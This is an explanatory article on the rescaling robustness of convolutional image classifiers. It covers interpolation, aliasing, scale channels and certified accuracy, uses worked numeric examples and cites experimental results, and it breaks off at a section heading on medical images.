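# Rescaling robustness of convolutional image classifiers and how it can be certified

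## What does it mean to rescale an image, and for a classifier to be robust to it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "yield sign". Many are convolutional neural networks, which apply small patterns of weights across the whole picture. Training sets those weights from labelled examples. Rescaling robustness is the degree to which such a network keeps returning the right label when the object in the picture gets larger or smaller, or when software resizes the picture before classification. Certifying this robustness means proving mathematically that the label stays right for every size within a stated range.

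Size changes are hard to avoid because the image of an object on a sensor changes size continuously with the object's distance, as Jansson and Lindeberg (2021) note in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*. An observer can turn to centre an object but usually cannot keep its distance constant. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) open *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* with the example of a traffic sign in front of a moving car. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, consider a runway that a landing aircraft must detect.

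### Inside a convolutional classifier

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and a colour image has three such grids. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map, with large values where the image resembles the filter's pattern. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps.

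The stride is the number of pixels a filter moves at each step, and a stride of 2 roughly halves the width and height of the map. Pooling also shrinks a map by replacing each small block of values with its maximum or average.

For example, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, used a small network to classify images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels. The first layer has 32 filters of 4 by 4 pixels with a stride of 2, producing 32 maps of 14 by 14. The second has 64 filters of the same size and stride, producing 64 maps of 7 by 7. Two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn those 3,136 numbers into 200 and then into ten class scores, one for each digit. The label is the class with the highest score.

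The receptive field of a value is the patch of the picture that can influence it. In this network it measures 4 by 4 pixels after the first layer and 10 by 10 after the second, regardless of what the picture shows. A digit's loop that is 8 pixels across fits inside the 10 by 10 field, but if the digit is enlarged by half, the loop becomes 12 pixels across and no longer fits. Jansson and Lindeberg conclude that the fixed filter size, together with the depth and the pooling, gives a standard convolutional network a preferred scale.

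### Three operations that share a name

The literature uses "scaling" for at least three operations, and a network can tolerate one of them and fail on another.

Content scaling enlarges or shrinks what an image shows while the number of pixels stays fixed. For example, as a car approaches a road sign, the sign covers more pixels and the outer part of the scene leaves the frame. The scale factor *s* is the number by which every length in the image is multiplied, so *s* = 1 leaves the image unchanged and *s* = 2 doubles every length.

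Resampling loss is the change left in a picture after software resizes it and then returns it to its original pixel count. For example, a website might store an uploaded photograph at half its width to save space, then enlarge it again for viewing. Objects in the photograph keep their original size and position but lose fine detail. Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, ran experiments on this operation, which they call "scaling interpolation error". They warn that it differs from the scaling in other certification work, where the object changes size and black padding fills the border.

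A resolution change gives the network an image with a different number of pixels. If a new camera has twice as many pixels along each side of its sensor and records the same field of view, a sign that used to span 20 pixels now spans 40. Some networks cannot process an image of a different size. The MNIST network above would turn a 56 by 56 image into 12,544 numbers, but its first fully connected layer accepts only 3,136. If software first shrinks the image to the expected size, the sign spans 20 pixels again, and the remaining difference comes from the two sensors and the resampling.

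### The scaling formula

Content scaling has a short definition. Let *u* and *v* be the horizontal and vertical position of a pixel, measured from the centre of the image, and let *I* be the original picture and *J* the rescaled one. Then

J(u, v) = I(u/s, v/s)

The formula maps each pixel of the new image back to the point in the original that supplies its value. Mapping forwards would leave holes, because at *s* = 2 the original pixels would land only on every second position.

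Take column 20 of a picture 28 pixels wide, counting from 0. The centre lies at 13.5, so *u* is 6.5. For a scale factor of 1.25 the source lies at 6.5/1.25 = 5.2 from the centre, which is column 18.7, where there is no pixel. Bilinear interpolation fills the gap with a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. If the source point lies a fraction *a* of the way from the left column to the right one, and a fraction *b* of the way from the upper row to the lower one, the value is

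(1 − a)(1 − b) · upper left + a(1 − b) · upper right + (1 − a)b · lower left + ab · lower right

Here *a* is 0.7, so column 19 supplies 70 per cent of the value and column 18 the other 30.

As the scale factor varies, a pixel's source point moves along a line through the centre, crossing from one group of four neighbours into the next. The curve of the pixel's value against the scale factor can therefore have a kink at each crossing. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* that the value changes continuously but not smoothly, which is one reason proofs about such transformations are harder than proofs about small independent changes to each pixel.

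When the factor is below 1, some source points fall outside the original picture, and the values the software uses there are called padding. Benchmarks normally use black, according to Durand and colleagues. They also tried grey, copies of the edge pixels, a mirror image of the picture and a wrapped-round copy of it. Their tests involved a camera turning sideways, so the results are only a hint about scaling. On 100 photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, they could prove robustness to turns of up to 2.5 degrees for 34 per cent with black padding and for 42 per cent with copied or mirrored edges. For turns of up to 5 degrees, the figure was between 7 and 9 per cent with every type of padding.

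Even "black padding" can be defined in more than one way. When a CIFAR-10 photograph is shrunk by 2 per cent, the source of its outermost column lies about 0.32 of a pixel beyond the last column of the original. Yang and colleagues' formula reduces a neighbouring pixel's weight gradually with distance, so the column keeps about 68 per cent of its brightness. *TSS* (2020), a paper on probabilistic certification, assigns zero to every point outside the pixel grid, which makes the same column completely black. A proof for one of these rules does not automatically apply to the other.

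The formula also only approximates what a moving camera records. When a real camera backs away from a sign, it captures more of the street, but the formula adds a black frame instead. Moving closer reveals new detail, which the formula can't reproduce because it only blends existing pixels. Durand and colleagues give an equation for how a flat object's image changes between two camera positions, including perspective. It reduces to pure scaling, and so matches the formula's geometry exactly, when the camera moves straight towards a sign that faces it. From any other angle, the sign changes shape as well as size.

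### Why the original does not come back

Shrinking destroys information, and a row of four pixels is enough to show it. Let their brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, be

0, 200, 40, 80

Bilinear interpolation to half the width places each new pixel midway between two old ones, so it takes their averages: 100 and 60. Enlarging this pair to four pixels again, with copies of the edge values as padding, gives

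100, 90, 70, 60

The bright second pixel is gone, and the values now decrease steadily from left to right. No enlargement method can reliably recover the original row, because the row 200, 0, 80, 40 also shrinks to 100 and 60. Scale factors therefore don't multiply on a pixel grid as they do in theory, where scaling by ½ and then by 2 amounts to scaling by 1.

Enlarging before shrinking does less harm. Doubling the original row to eight pixels and then halving it gives 25, 155, 65, 75, which still differs from the original but keeps the bright pixel in its place. The eight intermediate values are enough to recover the original four exactly, though plain averaging does not do so. Muravev and Petiushko say more generally that enlargement is in theory invertible and causes smaller interpolation errors, so shrinking is the greater challenge.

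Coarse sampling can also create patterns that were not in the original image, an effect called aliasing. For example, a row of stripes one pixel wide might have the values 0, 200, 0, 200 and so on. Keeping every third pixel yields 0, 200, 0, 200 again, but each pixel now stands for three pixels of the original, so the stripes appear three times too wide. Keeping every second pixel yields only 0s, or only 200s if the sampling starts one pixel later.

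Bilinear interpolation does not prevent aliasing when the reduction is large, because it reads only four neighbouring pixels for each new one, however far apart the sampled points are. For a network that predicts steering angles, Yang and colleagues cropped road scenes to 280 rows and resized them to 66. Plain bilinear interpolation reads at most two rows for each new one, so it uses at most 132 rows and ignores at least 148, unless the software first averages over a wider area, as some does. Aliasing can also arise inside a network, because a stride of 2 keeps only every second position.

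### Invariance and equivariance

A function of an image is invariant to scaling if its output does not change when the image is rescaled. With *F* for the function and S for scaling by the factor *s*,

F(S(I)) = F(I) for every image I and every factor s

It is equivariant if the output changes in a known, matching way:

F(S(I)) = T(F(I))

where T is a transformation that depends on the factor but never on the image. Jansson and Lindeberg call this property covariance, the older word in their field, and treat invariance as the special case in which T does nothing.

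If a digit moves to the right in an image, the feature map of a convolutional layer moves with it (strides and borders aside), so the layer is equivariant to shifts. The final label should be invariant, meaning that it stays the same. A network can turn equivariance into invariance by pooling over all positions, which discards the information about where the pattern was. Layers with ordinary filters are generally not equivariant to rescaling. Enlarging the digit doesn't usually produce an enlarged copy of its feature map, because the filter stays the same size.

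Many papers use "scale invariance" loosely. Jansson and Lindeberg object that it sometimes means only that a network can process objects of varying sizes, and they reserve the term for an output that does not change with scale. They doubt that a network that processes fine and coarse detail in the same way can achieve full invariance over factors of 100 or more. For example, a sign 50 pixels wide, shrunk by a factor of 100, would be half a pixel wide and impossible to recognise.

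In certification papers, a classifier is robust to rescaling on a given image if it labels the image correctly at every scaling factor in a limited range. The scores may change as long as the correct label's score stays highest. Invariance is stricter in that the scores must stay the same for every image and every factor. But it doesn't require correct labels, so a classifier that gives every image the same scores, with "stop sign" highest, is invariant but useless.

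### Three standards of robustness

Suppose a classifier must handle scale factors from 0.9 to 1.1. The most lenient measure of its robustness is average accuracy, the share of correct answers when the test images are rescaled by various factors in that range. This describes typical performance if the factors in use resemble those in the test. But the average can be high even when no image is classified correctly across the whole range. If each of 100 images is misclassified at just one of 50 factors, the average is 98 per cent.

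A stricter measure searches for the worst factor for each image, and counts the image as correct only if no factor in the search changes the answer. In the same example this accuracy is zero. But a search can try only finitely many of the infinitely many factors in the range. Muravev and Petiushko measured robustness to a brightness adjustment in this way, moving outwards from the unmodified image in steps of 0.01 (0.1 for some classifiers) until the label was wrong, and they acknowledge that the result can be over-optimistic. The kinks in the pixel curves show that a value can rise and fall again between two neighbouring steps, where a search would miss the change.

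Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a proof for every factor in the range. Batten and colleagues state the condition as a minimum. Take the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, and find the smallest value of this difference over all the images that the transformation can produce. If it is positive for every rival, the label cannot change. Computing that minimum exactly is usually too hard, so most verifiers, the programs that attempt the proof, compute a lower limit for it. (Such proofs can be deterministic, or probabilistic with a small stated chance of error.)

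For the same images and range, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified figure and the figure from a search, because the verifier may fail to prove that a robust image is robust and the search may miss a failure. A positive lower limit proves that the image is robust, but a negative one leaves it undecided, as Batten and colleagues stress. Cohen and colleagues ran two verifiers on the same network and the same 100 CIFAR-10 images, with content scaling of up to 1 per cent either way. The network classified 79 per cent of the unmodified images correctly. The older verifier certified 69 per cent and theirs certified 75, so at least six images were robust but the older verifier had failed to prove it. For the four images that make up the difference between 75 and 79 per cent, it is unclear from these figures whether the network misclassifies a rescaled version or the newer verifier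 failed to prove robustness.

### How papers write a range of scale factors

Cohen and colleagues list scaling ranges as [-2, 2] and as Sc(2), where the numbers are percentages. Elsewhere their paper defines scaling by λ as dividing the coordinates by λ, so reading the numbers as factors would give a range from −2 to 2, which includes division by zero. Yang and colleagues define Sc(λ) as scaling of plus or minus λ per cent, and in a worked example they turn plus or minus 2 per cent into factors from 0.98 to 1.02. Their results also include the network that Cohen and colleagues tested under Sc(2), with the same clean accuracy of 26.1 per cent and the label "Scale (2%)". *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) instead writes S(λ) for a range of 1 ± λ, so the same interval would be S(0.02).

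These are small changes. In a picture 32 pixels wide, a factor of 1.02 moves the content at the left and right edges by about a third of a pixel, and everything nearer the centre by less. For a camera 50 metres from a sign, the same factor corresponds to moving one metre closer, which a car at 50 kilometres an hour does in less than a tenth of a second. The largest size in Sc(2) is 1.04 times the smallest, whereas in what Jansson and Lindeberg call a scale range of 8, it is eight times the smallest.

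## How much do ordinary convolutional classifiers change their answers when sizes change, and why?

Enlarging a photograph by 1 per cent can change the label that a convolutional classifier gives it. Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed this in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, using networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They shrank each photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it in a black frame of 224 by 224 pixels, and then repeated the process with a shorter side of 101 pixels. People cannot see the difference between the two pictures, but the more modern networks tested changed their top label about 30 per cent of the time. When the photograph nearly filled the frame, at around 220 pixels, they changed it about 10 per cent of the time.

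Every photograph received the same change, with no search for one that would be especially harmful. The count also includes switches from one wrong label to another, so it measures how often the classifier's answers change rather than how much accuracy it loses.

Azulay and Weiss got similar results when they kept the size fixed and shifted the picture by one pixel, and these experiments show how much the sensitivity depends on training. They tested two copies of ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, from two software packages. With the small picture in a black frame, the shift changed one copy's label for 20 per cent of the photographs and the other's for 29 per cent. With ordinary crops, the figures were 6 and 14 per cent.

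Newer convolutional networks change their labels less often when an image shifts by one pixel. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved an ordinary crop by one pixel and found that ResNet-50 changed its label in 5.5 per cent of cases. A small version of ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, did so in 3.9 per cent of cases, and a large version in 2.1 per cent. An adversary who picks the worst one-pixel shift for each photograph can change ResNet-50's label for 13.6 per cent of photographs and the large ConvNeXt's for 5.7 per cent. These tests did not include changes of size.

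### Content scaling: larger and smaller objects

In *Impact of Scaled Image on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu and Shi (2022) tested how enlargement affects accuracy by cutting between 6 and 60 pixels from the width and height of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and enlarging what remained to the original size with bilinear interpolation. At the largest cut, the accuracy of ResNet50 fell from 85.8 to 75.0 per cent, and five other designs lost between 9.5 and 13.1 points. Deeper versions of ResNet were more accurate throughout but lost almost as much. The 152-layer version fell from 88.9 to 79.0 per cent and the 18-layer version from 77.9 to 66.9.

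Hu and Shi don't state the scale factors, which depend on the size of each photograph. Cutting 60 pixels from a 224-pixel side gives a factor of about 1.37, but only about 1.14 from a 500-pixel side. Cropping also removes part of the scene, and sometimes part of the object.

In Hu and Shi's figures, the first cut of 6 pixels reduced accuracy roughly two to three times as much as the next 6 in all six designs. ResNet50, for instance, lost 1.2 points and then 0.7. The change of size was about the same in both steps, so some of the loss probably comes from the blur that bilinear resampling adds at any enlargement, however small. Hu and Shi also noticed that errors came and went as the magnification increased. A photograph of a snail could get a wrong label at one factor and the right one at a larger factor, which makes a search over a few factors unreliable.

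Shrinking the object lowers accuracy more. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut the object out of each ImageNet photograph, filled the hole with a plausible background, and pasted the object back at one of three sizes. The whole image was always 224 by 224 pixels. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, for centred objects.

| Network and background | Unmodified photograph | Object 112 pixels wide | 84 pixels | 56 pixels |
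|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base, own background | 85.9 | 79.8 | 74.4 | 59.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, random background | – | 67.4 | 50.8 | 20.2 |
| ResNet-50, own background | 80.2 | 72.4 | 62.2 | 45.8 |
| ResNet-50, random background | – | 55.9 | 23.4 | 11.8 |

Objects in ImageNet fill about half the pixels on average, equivalent to a square 158 pixels wide. The three sizes are therefore scale factors of roughly 0.7, 0.5 and 0.35 for a typical photograph. ConvNeXt-Base does better than ResNet-50 at every size, but its training also included a much larger set of photographs, so its design may not explain the whole difference.

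The gap between the two backgrounds widens as the object shrinks, from 12 points to 39 for ConvNeXt-Base. A network that recognises a fish partly by the water around it gets less information from the fish when the fish is small, so a misleading background affects its answer more. Only the object shrinks here, whereas moving a camera back would shrink the background too.

Accuracy falls less when sizes change less. In *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer*, Rahman, Yang and colleagues (2025) also resized only the object, by factors from 0.7 to 1.3. They tested Swin, a transformer, which is a network that works mainly by comparing parts of the image with one another. Its accuracy was 79.6 per cent at a factor of 1, 74.7 at 0.7 and 78.5 at 1.3, so sensitivity to size is not limited to convolutional networks.

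### Resampling loss and resolution change

Networks tolerate a moderate loss of detail fairly well if the object keeps its size. *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026) tested EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, on 1,882 pictures of birds. The researchers shrank each picture from 224 pixels to a smaller size and enlarged it again, to imitate a distant bird seen through a zoom lens. Average recall across species (the share of each species' pictures that the network identified correctly) was 93.7 per cent for the unreduced pictures, 91.2 after reduction to 128 pixels, 81.6 after reduction to 64 and 64.4 after reduction to 32.

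Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025), in *LR0.FM*, did the same with 66 networks on 15 sets of images. These networks learned from captioned pictures and classify a new picture by comparing it with a short text for each possible label. Their average accuracy began to fall noticeably only when pictures were reduced below 64 by 64 pixels. The bird classifier had already lost 12 points at that size, perhaps because similar species differ in small details. The five convolutional networks, all versions of ResNet, were the least robust, and larger networks generally did better than smaller ones.

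There is less evidence on resolution change. ResNet50 can accept images of other sizes because it averages each final feature map over all positions. Halving the number of pixels along each side of an image causes the same difficulty for its filters as content scaling by 0.5, but without the black border.

Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, may have measured how much classifiers are affected by changes in size. He shrank the input images for 20 ImageNet classifiers and recorded the smallest relative size at which each kept a fixed fraction of its original accuracy. But he doesn't give the fraction or say whether the images were enlarged again before classification. If they were, the results measure the effect of detail lost in resampling. One of the 20, the transformer ViT-B/16, normally accepts only one image size, which hints that the images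 were enlarged.

Whichever operation it was, more accurate classifiers withstood more of it, with a correlation of −0.89 between accuracy and the smallest tolerable size. The fitted line is

smallest tolerable size = 1.639 − 1.282 × accuracy

so a classifier with 70 per cent accuracy would tolerate a reduction to about 0.74 of the original size, and one with 84 per cent a reduction to about 0.56. The number of parameters explained 37 per cent of the variation by itself but added almost nothing once accuracy was in the model. This may explain why Pathak and colleagues found larger networks more robust, since larger networks are often more accurate too.

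A network above the line is less tolerant, because it needs a larger picture than its accuracy predicts, but Kirupakaran describes it as more tolerant. Read correctly, his figures show that ConvNeXt-Tiny is slightly more tolerant than predicted and Swin-T slightly less. The differences between families of networks were not statistically significant.

### Filters have a fixed size

A one-dimensional filter with the weights −1, 2, −1 detects a thin bright line on a dark background. The usual next step replaces negative outputs with zero. For the row 0, 10, 0, the result is 2 × 10 − 0 − 0 = 20.

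Enlarging the line by a factor of 3 with linear interpolation, the one-dimensional form of the bilinear rule, turns it into 3.3, 6.7, 10, 6.7, 3.3. The filter now gives 20 − 6.7 − 6.7 = 6.7 at the centre and zero everywhere else. A later layer that needs a strong response from this filter will miss the line. Another filter in the same layer might respond to the wider line, but the network processes the two lines as different patterns unless it has been trained to treat them as equivalent.

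*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports a test that fits this account. Modifying a convolutional network to average its feature maps over all positions made it much steadier when objects moved, but no better than the original when they changed size. Accuracy followed a bell-shaped curve in every case, peaking at a scale factor of 1. Averaging retains a filter's response when its position changes, so it doesn't help if the filter fails to respond to the resized object.

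The curve would also peak at 1 if the networks had learned only the sizes in their training set, so this test does not isolate the effect of the filters. Jansson and Lindeberg built MNIST Large Scale, a set of handwritten digits, to test more directly how networks handle sizes absent from training.

### Strides keep different values at different sizes

Fixed filters explain why large changes of size cause errors, but a 1 per cent change hardly alters a filter's input. Azulay and Weiss attribute the errors from such small changes to aliasing inside the network.

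A short example shows how it happens. Take a row of 15 pixels with thin lines at columns 3 and 11, counting from 0:

0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0

The centre is column 7, so each line lies 4 pixels away from it. A scale factor of 1.25 moves the lines to a distance of 5 pixels, and linear interpolation gives

0, 2, 10, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 10, 2, 0

With a stride of 1, the line filter gives 20 at columns 3 and 11 for the original, 16 at columns 2 and 12 for the enlarged copy, and zero elsewhere. The output of a layer that adds up all responses therefore changes modestly, from 40 to 32.

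With a stride of 2, the filter visits only columns 0, 2, 4 and so on. Its outputs are

original: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

enlarged: 0, 16, 0, 0, 0, 0, 16, 0

The totals are now 0 for the original and 32 for the enlarged copy. The layer misses both lines in the original because they fall on odd columns, and it detects both in the enlarged copy because they fall on even ones. A slightly larger scaling factor would move them off the even columns again.

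Azulay and Weiss state the condition under which a stride does no harm. Let r(x) be the response at position x, and let xᵢ be the positions that the stride keeps. If a fixed interpolation function B can rebuild every response from the kept ones,

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

then adding up both sides over all x gives

Σₓ r(x) = K · Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

where K is a constant. The total over the kept positions is then proportional to the total over all positions, which does not depend on where the pattern lies. The sampling theorem of Shannon and Nyquist says when such a B exists: the layer must sample at least twice as often as the fastest variation in the response. A response that jumps from 0 to 20 and back within two pixels varies too fast for a stride of 2.

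The standard remedy is to blur before sampling. In the example, a blur with the weights ¼, ½, ¼ spreads each response over three columns. The even columns then hold 5, 5, 5 and 5 for the original and 8 and 8 for the enlarged copy. The totals, 20 and 16, are in the same proportion as without the stride.

But if the next layer subtracts 6 from every value and replaces negative results with zero, the totals become 0 and 4, and the original pattern is lost again. Azulay and Weiss give a similar example for a shifted pattern and conclude that blurring guarantees stability only in a purely linear system.

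Their experiments support this account. They trained simple classifiers on the outputs of a network's intermediate layers and shifted the picture by one pixel. Classifiers based on early layers changed their label less than 5 per cent of the time, and the rate rose with depth as strides accumulated. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the deepest networks they tested, the strides multiply to 60, so an exact match is certain for only one shift in 3,600. A small network without strides, trained on CIFAR-10, gave the same answer wherever the picture lay, even for pictures of a size it had not been trained on. Its accuracy was about 80 per cent, similar to a version with strides. Omitting strides requires too much computation for large images.

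Azulay and Weiss tested networks that Richard Zhang had retrained with a blur before each stride. Shifting a small framed picture by one pixel still changed the label about 15 per cent of the time. More thorough changes work better. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a transformer redesigned to avoid aliasing throughout. The redesigned transformer kept the same label for 99.2 per cent of pictures after a random whole-pixel shift, compared with 83.7 per cent for the original design. For half-pixel shifts the figures were 98.7 and 82.0 per cent. The two designs were almost equally accurate.

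All these experiments shifted the picture rather than resizing it, so they support the explanation of size changes only indirectly. They are relevant because a small enlargement shifts each part of the picture by a slightly different distance, usually a fraction of a pixel. Enlarging a framed picture from 100 to 101 pixels, for example, moves no part by more than one pixel. The half-pixel results are therefore more relevant than the whole-pixel ones. In the same comparison, a competing design gave the same label for every whole-pixel shift but for only 87.5 per cent of half-pixel shifts.

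### Training photographs show a narrow range of sizes

A network could learn to compensate for its strides, because training usually includes random crops of each photograph at various positions and sizes. Azulay and Weiss argue that it learns this only for pictures that resemble its training set. Photographers tend to centre the subject and fill the frame with it. Nearly all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups of the face, and the distance between the dog's eyes varies little.

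Two of their results fit this explanation. The rise from about 10 to 30 per cent as the framed picture shrinks from 220 to 100 pixels occurs within the same networks, so the architecture alone can't account for it. They also used ordinary crops and measured how typical each photograph was by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30 per cent of the time.

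Unusual photographs may be harder to classify, so that small disturbances are enough to change a network's answer. Azulay and Weiss checked whether one network's confidence in a photograph predicted how stable the other networks' answers were. It did, but apparently less well than the photograph's similarity to the training set.

Changing the training set is a more direct test. Fatima and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on equal numbers of pictures from every combination of size, position and background. Its accuracy on centred objects 56 pixels wide rose from 46 to 62 per cent with the original background, and from 12 to 55 per cent with a random one. Accuracy on objects 112 pixels wide was still higher, at 77 and 75 per cent respectively. The remaining gap may come from the detail an object loses when it shrinks to 56 pixels, which no choice of training pictures can restore.

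## Do multi-scale pooling and skip connections make a network invariant to scale?

Many convolutional networks combine coarse and fine information, which can make them more tolerant of size changes but doesn't make them invariant. InceptionResNetV2, for example, has parallel filters of several sizes, skip connections and global average pooling, and it was trained with random rescaling. Yet Azulay and Weiss show a photograph for which a one-pixel increase in size sharply lowers the network's score for the correct class.

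### Parts that combine several scales

An Inception module applies filters of several sizes side by side to the same feature maps, for example 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 pixels, and stacks the resulting maps. A pattern too large for one filter may fit another. Training sets the weights of each filter separately, so the 5 by 5 filters are generally not enlarged copies of the 3 by 3 ones.

Dilated filters cover a larger area with the same number of weights by leaving gaps between the pixels they read. A 3 by 3 filter spans 3 pixels at a dilation rate of 1, 5 at a rate of 2 and 9 at a rate of 4. Some networks apply several rates in parallel, usually with separate weights for each. A filter with gaps can miss a thin line that falls between the pixels it reads, much as a filter applied with a stride can.

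Spatial pyramid pooling divides each final feature map into grids of, say, 1 by 1, 2 by 2 and 4 by 4 cells and keeps the largest value in each cell, so every map yields 21 numbers, whatever its size. With pyramid pooling over its 64 maps, the small MNIST network from Yang and colleagues would pass 1,344 numbers to its first fully connected layer whether the image was 28 by 28 or 56 by 56 pixels. The network could then accept both sizes, but the numbers could still differ between the two images.

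Feature pyramids are common in object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. Shallow layers produce detailed maps with small receptive fields, and deep layers produce coarse maps with large ones. The detector enlarges the deep maps, adds them to the shallower ones and makes predictions at each level, so it can find small objects on the detailed maps and large objects on the coarse ones. Doubling an object's size doesn't simply move its response up one level, because the maps come from different layers, even if the detector uses the same prediction weights at every level.

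Global average pooling, which replaces each final map with its average, discards information about an object's position but not its size. Suppose a filter responds equally strongly all over a patch of grass. Enlarging the patch by a factor of 1.5 multiplies its area by 2.25, and the average also rises by a factor of 2.25 as long as the patch stays within the frame.

A skip connection carries the input of one or more layers past them and adds it to their output. If *x* is the input and *g* stands for the layers in between, the result is

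y = x + g(x)

and a second block of the same kind gives

z = x + g₁(x) + g₂(x + g₁(x))

If each *g* consists of two 3 by 3 filters with a stride of 1, the three terms have receptive fields 1, 5 and 9 pixels wide. The sum therefore combines short paths that respond to small patterns with longer paths that can respond to larger ones. According to the review *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), researchers introduced skip connections for a different reason, to overcome difficulties in training very deep networks.

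### Why several scales are not enough

A one-dimensional network with two branches is enough to show how a network can process two sizes without being invariant. The first branch applies the line filter −1, 2, −1. The second applies an enlarged copy of it, with each weight repeated three times and divided by three:

−⅓, −⅓, −⅓, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓

Each branch keeps its largest response at any position. The input is a bar with a brightness of 10 on a dark background.

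| Width of bar | Small filter | Large filter | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 20 | 6.7 | 26.7 | 20 |
| 2 pixels | 10 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 13.3 |
| 3 pixels | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 9 pixels | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

If the network adds the two branches and reports a line whenever the sum exceeds 25, it finds the bars that are 1 and 3 pixels wide and misses the other two. Stacking the outputs, as an Inception module does, doesn't solve the problem, because the next layer receives 20 and 6.7 for the narrowest bar but 10 and 20 for the bar three times as wide. That layer may learn to treat the two pairs alike, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

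The maximum is the same for widths of 1 and 3 because tripling the width moves the response of 20 from the first branch to the second. Let Fₖ be the branch whose filter is enlarged by a factor of 3ᵏ, and let S enlarge an image by a factor of 3. Then

Fₖ₊₁(S(I)) = Fₖ(I)

Enlarging the image shifts the list of branch outputs by one place, which doesn't change the maximum. This works only if the branches use the same weights at different sizes. If the large filter were half as strong, both branches would give 10 for the 3-pixel bar, and the maximum would fall from 20 to 10.

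Jansson and Lindeberg call such branches scale channels. They conclude that a network is in principle invariant if its channels share weights and it takes the maximum or average of their outputs. The toy network shows why they add "in principle". A bar 2 pixels wide falls between the widths its two filters match, and a bar 9 pixels wide would produce a response of 20 only in a third branch, which the network lacks. The average is more easily disturbed than the maximum because every output affects it. When the bar grows from 1 pixel to 3, the output of 20 moves from the first branch to the second, where it replaces a 6.7, and the first branch now outputs 10, so the average rises from 13.3 to 15.

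Resampling causes a further error. The values in the table are for enlargement that repeats each pixel three times. Linear interpolation blurs the enlarged bar instead, which lowers the maximum from 20 to 13.3.

The maximum is therefore invariant only for scale factors that match the spacing of the branches, and only while the strongest response stays within their range. The image must also have enough resolution, and its borders must not interfere. Two early designs tried to build in tolerance to size. Kanazawa, Sharma and Jacobs (2014), in *Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks*, added no parameters and tested their design on a modified MNIST. *Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) describes a network with several columns of filters, each responding to patterns of a different size. Ordinary Inception modules and pyramid pooling lack the shared weights, so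 any invariance in those networks has to come from training.

### Size information inside trained networks

Graziani, Lompech and colleagues (2021), in *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs*, measured how well an object's size can be predicted from the layers of a trained network. They used photographs of albatrosses, kites (the birds) and racing cars, each with a box drawn around a single object, and defined size as the area of the box divided by the area of the image. For each layer, they averaged every feature map over all positions and fitted a linear formula that predicts size from these averages, using 70 per cent of the photographs in a class for fitting and the rest for testing.

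The table gives the R² of the formula's predictions of albatross size from InceptionV3, whose modules are named mixed0 to mixed10. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

| Layer | Trained network | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| mixed2 | −3.12 | −14.4 |
| mixed3 | 0.59 | −0.47 |
| mixed6 | 0.79 | −0.54 |
| mixed8 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
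| mixed10 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Class scores | −0.12 | −0.13 |

Size information appears at mixed3, peaks at mixed8 and has disappeared from the class scores. Results were similar for ResNet50 and for the other two classes. Networks with random weights show almost none of this pattern, so it comes from training, not from the architecture alone. Graziani and colleagues conclude that the network becomes invariant mostly in its last fully connected layer. Parallel filters and skip connections in the earlier layers evidently do not remove size information.

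But a low R² is weak evidence of invariance. The first three modules also have negative values, which Graziani and colleagues attribute to receptive fields too small to measure an object. They also acknowledge that a layer may contain size information that a linear formula can't extract. The class scores could therefore still depend on size nonlinearly, and the label changes that Azulay and Weiss found show that the scores do sometimes depend on size.

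Andrearczyk, Graziani and colleagues (2020) point out in *Consistency of Scale Equivariance in Internal Representations of CNNs* that a large object covers more of each map and so raises the map's average. This effect could account for part of the size information. But different maps respond to different objects, so a formula based only on this effect should fail on a new class. The team fitted a formula to albatrosses, measuring size as the square root of the area ratio, and tested it on the other classes. R² was 0.84 for albatrosses, 0.75 for kites and 0.56 for racing cars. The formula used only about 40 of the 1,280 maps in mixed8, which suggests that a small set of maps encodes size for quite different objects.

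Kirupakaran also compared how stable his classifiers' internal features remained as images shrank. Classifiers with more stable features did not tolerate more shrinking (correlation −0.003). With only 20 classifiers, this estimate is imprecise (95 per cent interval −0.53 to 0.48). But the result is compatible with the InceptionV3 measurements, since a network can keep the right label while its internal features change with size.

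### Image size and medical images
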